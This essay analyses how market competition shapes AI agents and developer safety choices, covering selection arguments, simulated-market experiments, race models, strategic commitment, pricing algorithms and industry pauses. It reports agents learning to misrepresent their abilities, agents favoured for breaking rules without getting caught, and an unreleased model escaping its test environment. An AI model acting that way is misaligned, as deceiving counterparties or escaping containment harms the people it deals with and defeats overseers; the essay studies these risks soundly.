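In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US research group, compares the market to natural selection. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents seem to meet all three, since firms give them different goals and limits, developers build each version on the last, and companies copy whatever works for their competitors. Things can evolve this way without reproducing. Web browsers did, for example, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

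Hendrycks expects an agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that must never break it, because the first agent has more options and benefits whenever it can break the law without getting caught, even if it rarely does. He also expects firms to remove human checks that go months or years without a correction. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he cites the move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could read, to neural networks that work better but nobody fully understands. Developers did give up something valuable in that move, but they had no equally capable program with readable rules to choose instead.

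The argument omits how fast selection works. If sales of unrestricted agents grew 2% a year faster than sales of restricted ones, unrestricted agents would take about 222 years to go from 10% of the market to 90%, because the ratio of unrestricted to restricted sales would have to rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. With a 20% advantage, it would take 24 years. Firms can copy a successful competitor much faster than this, but they can also copy its precautions.

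Hendrycks acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, responding to a similar argument by other researchers, has called today's AI systems "domesticated, not feral". People decide which systems to copy, as breeders do with animals, and breeders have produced many docile ones. However, they have also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because selecting for one trait can bring along an unwanted one.

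### Twenty agents doing arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced this effect. In each of 25 rounds, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each copy started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

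In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, a third group had no payments and lost two agents at random each round. The agents never learned the rules or how well they were doing. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

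| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Agents in the first market had to get more than 80% of their answers right to make money, and selection produced careful agents. In the second market, they had to write fewer than 100 tokens, and selection produced nearly useless agents, with surviving prompts that included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Working through a problem takes tokens, so accuracy collapsed even though no rule penalised accuracy. The changes under random replacement could be due to chance.

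The result partly supports Hendrycks, because a harmful trait spread without any agent intending it. It also shows that the same process can favour care when customers penalise mistakes. The second market resembles real businesses whose customers pay without checking the work.

The experiment can't show whether strategic awareness survives competition. All the agents used the same model, and they never bargained, traded or reacted to one another. Real owners would also deliberately rewrite a failing prompt instead of waiting for a lucky variation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe their study as a demonstration under minimal conditions, and adjusted some settings after a pilot.

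Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions, and they learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving for ten generations, keeping the more successful half each time. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The effect of selection on honesty may therefore depend on the model as well as the market.

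### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

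Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, it adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The two teams would each be twice as well off if both took full precautions, but neither has reason to do so alone.

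The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams learns its own capability, or if both capabilities become public. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is in capability.

For the manufacturer, the model's important assumption is that losing is terrible. If the runners-up got 80% of what the winner gets, *e* would be 0.2, and even five teams would take full precautions. A market for purchasing agents is probably closer to this, because a vendor with the second-best product still has customers. The model also assumes that precautions slow a team down and never attract buyers, and it leaves out liability for accidents. It fits firms that buy software much less well than it fits developers who expect everything to depend on who builds the first superhuman AI.

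### When a fixed agent earns more

Economists have long known that a restriction can be an advantage if others can see it and have to adapt to it, although Hendrycks's argument and the race model both treat restraint as a handicap. In 1960 Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator who can't give way may get better terms from a counterpart who can. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied the idea to companies and showed that an owner can earn more by hiring a manager who pursues something other than profit.

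Suppose two firms make the same product, and the margin on each unit (price minus cost) is $90 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make in total. If each firm has a flexible agent that maximises its profit given what the other does, each makes half the difference between 90 and the other's output. They settle at 30 units each, with a margin of $30 per unit, and each earns $900.

Now suppose one firm replaces its agent with a simple program that always makes 45 units, and the other firm knows it. The flexible agent's best response is 22.5 units. The margin falls to $22.50, so the fixed firm earns $1,012.50 and the flexible firm $506.25. If both firms commit to 45, the margin is zero and neither earns anything.

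| | Second firm flexible | Second firm fixed at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm flexible** | $900 each | First $506.25, second $1,012.50 |
| **First firm fixed at 45** | First $1,012.50, second $506.25 | Nothing for either |

The fixed program wins because it can't cut its output when doing so would be profitable. Once the other firm has cut its output to 22.5, a flexible agent would reduce its own from 45 to 33.75 and earn about $1,139. A competitor that expected this wouldn't have cut its output. Gwern and Hendrycks both rely on the rule that an agent with more options does at least as well. That rule holds if everyone else's behaviour stays the same, but it can fail when competitors see an agent's options and take them into account.

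The commitment helps only if the competitor sees it and responds. If the other firm doesn't know about the program and keeps making 30 units, the fixed firm earns only $675, less than if it had stayed flexible. A cautious limit also lowers profit, even when it is visible. A program that visibly never made more than 20 units would earn $700, while its competitor made 35 and earned $1,225. Since only an aggressive commitment gives a firm an advantage in this market, the result offers little reassurance to a firm that wants to narrow its agent for safety.

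In this example, selection would preserve both types. If a large number of firms met in random pairs and gradually copied whichever type earned more, fixed programs would do well while rare and badly once common, because they earn very little when paired with each other. The population would settle at two fixed programs for every nine flexible agents, with both types earning an average of about $828.

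A fixed program needs no understanding of power, but somebody had to work out that 45 was the right number. The firm could have a strategically aware adviser choose the number and the simple program carry it out. Strategic delegation is therefore a stronger argument for limiting an agent's actions than for limiting the knowledge of the firm's AI.

### Choosing an agent with competitors in mind

Online shops already choose between faster and slower pricing software. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

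In the model, a slow retailer knows that a fast one will respond to any price it sets, so it has less reason to cut prices. For example, suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 60 units minus twice its own price in dollars plus the other's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $20 and earn $800. If a slow shop sets its price for the week and a fast shop then responds, the slow shop charges $21.43 and earns about $804, while the fast shop charges $20.36 and earns about $829.

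The shop that changes its prices more slowly earns more than it would if both were equally fast, though less than its competitor. That would satisfy a firm that only has to cover its costs, but in Hendrycks's argument the firm would still lose ground, because selection depends on relative performance. Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing algorithms raised average prices in the market they studied by 5% and profits by 10%, so customers pay for this restraint.

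Simple rules can also fail badly when no one watches them. One bookseller on Amazon priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a competitor's price, while the competitor set its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Together, the two rules drove the price to nearly $24 million.

Learning slowly can be more profitable even when both firms are free to learn fast. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that each choose how quickly their pricing program learns to replace a high price with a low one. If undercutting is most profitable while the competitor's price is still high, faster learning is always more profitable. But if a firm gains more by matching a low price than by undercutting a high one, learning fast also makes its competitor learn faster, which shortens the profitable period for both. In one example, a firm earns the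 most by learning about 9% more slowly than its competitor. This is a theoretical result about two firms with very simple programs, and again customers pay higher prices for longer.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply the idea to bargaining. An owner usually wants a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the owner is, and an AI's preferences are easier to choose than an employee's. Suppose a bracket is worth $5 to the manufacturer and costs the supplier $3 to make. Two flexible agents might agree on $4. If the supplier can see that the manufacturer's agent can't pay more than $3.25, it may accept that price rather than lose the sale. If the supplier then installs an agent that can't accept less than $4.75, there is no deal, and each side loses the $1 it would have gained at $4. Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom to design preferences could lead to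 a race to the bottom.

A simple program may have an advantage because other firms can check it. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can be sure what an agent built on a large language model is pursuing, so a supplier may doubt that such an agent will stick to its price limit. The supplier can read a ten-line program that rejects every price above $3.25. But a price limit in the payment system would be just as convincing, and the manufacturer could keep using the general model.

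They also note that, as in the experiments with pricing agents, an agent's value depends on which agents other firms have bought.

### Developers that hold back

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers who value safety give companies some reason to invest in it, but that competition could still lead companies to invest too little, especially if customers can't judge how safe a product is.

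Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI showed this restraint without an agreement, which the race model wouldn't predict. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, but adds that agreement might be difficult.

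OpenAI didn't visibly lose customers in the first weeks of the pause. Demand for its Astra model was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve everyone willing to pay probably loses little at first by delaying its next model, but it would lose more later if a competitor released a better one.

Since then OpenAI has proposed shared limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

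Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also praises competition for driving progress and giving people choice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would need safeguards before each increase in capability.

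Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially important for strategic awareness because reinforcement learning teaches a model to act on what it knows, while perplexity measures what it has learned from text. Developers could therefore all keep within the limit and still compete to sell models that plan better.

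Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some limits in law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals, including outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if developers coordinate, which suggests that competition affects what the company does now.

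In the race model, publishing such figures would be a mistake, because teams that know each other's capabilities take greater risks. But the model doesn't allow teams to make agreements, which real developers might be able to do. They would need figures like these to tell whether anyone was breaking an agreement.

Axios reported on November 24 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. If the report is right, both companies are giving up sales, at least for now, but using the models for their own research may offset some of that loss. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Carlsmith's definition of deployment includes models that shape a company's research, even if they are unreleased.

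The developers propose to delay capable models, monitor them or keep them from customers. None of these steps produces a narrow model, so any model they eventually sell could be as strategically aware as one released without limits.

### What a single defector changes

Suppose several developers each earn $10 billion a year while all of them hold back. One that secretly stops holding back earns $15 billion a year until the others notice. After that they all stop, and each earns $8 billion. Let *d* be the value that a developer places on next year's profit compared with this year's, and let *k* be the number of years before the others notice. Holding back is the more profitable choice if

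10 ≥ 15(1 − *d*^*k*) + 8*d*^*k*,

which means that *d*^*k* must be at least 5/7. If the others notice after one year, a developer has to value next year's profit at 71% or more of this year's, and most companies do. If it takes three years, the figure is 89%. Outside evaluators could help by shortening the delay. They would make little difference to a developer that expected the winner to end the competition for good, because it wouldn't expect any later years in which competitors could respond.

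The threat is also unattractive in itself, because the other firms would punish the defector by abandoning their own precautions. They could instead keep their limits and accept a smaller market share, and they are more likely to do so if customers or governments reward them for it.

When a firm doesn't hold back, its market share may be a poor guide to the risk it creates, although the two are closely related for ordinary harms, such as agents that lie to suppliers. If four of five equally sized vendors stop selling agents that lie, about a fifth of the lying remains. If customers then move to the fifth vendor until it has 60% of the market, the lying rises to about 60% of its original level.

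Catastrophic risk works differently, because one system may be enough. If each developer that doesn't hold back has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of *k* such developers does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When *p* is 1%, five reckless developers create a risk of about 4.9%, and persuading four of them to hold back reduces it to 1%. When *p* is 50%, the same restraint reduces the risk from about 97% to 50%. Restraint by most of the industry therefore removes most of the risk if each defector is fairly unlikely to cause a disaster, but a much smaller share if a disaster is likely as soon as anyone goes ahead.

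The formula treats all defectors as equally dangerous. A developer with 2% of sales could have the most capable model and create most of the risk, particularly if it used the model for its own research and hardly sold it. A vendor with half the market for agents that buy brackets might add almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, even if it let them bargain freely.
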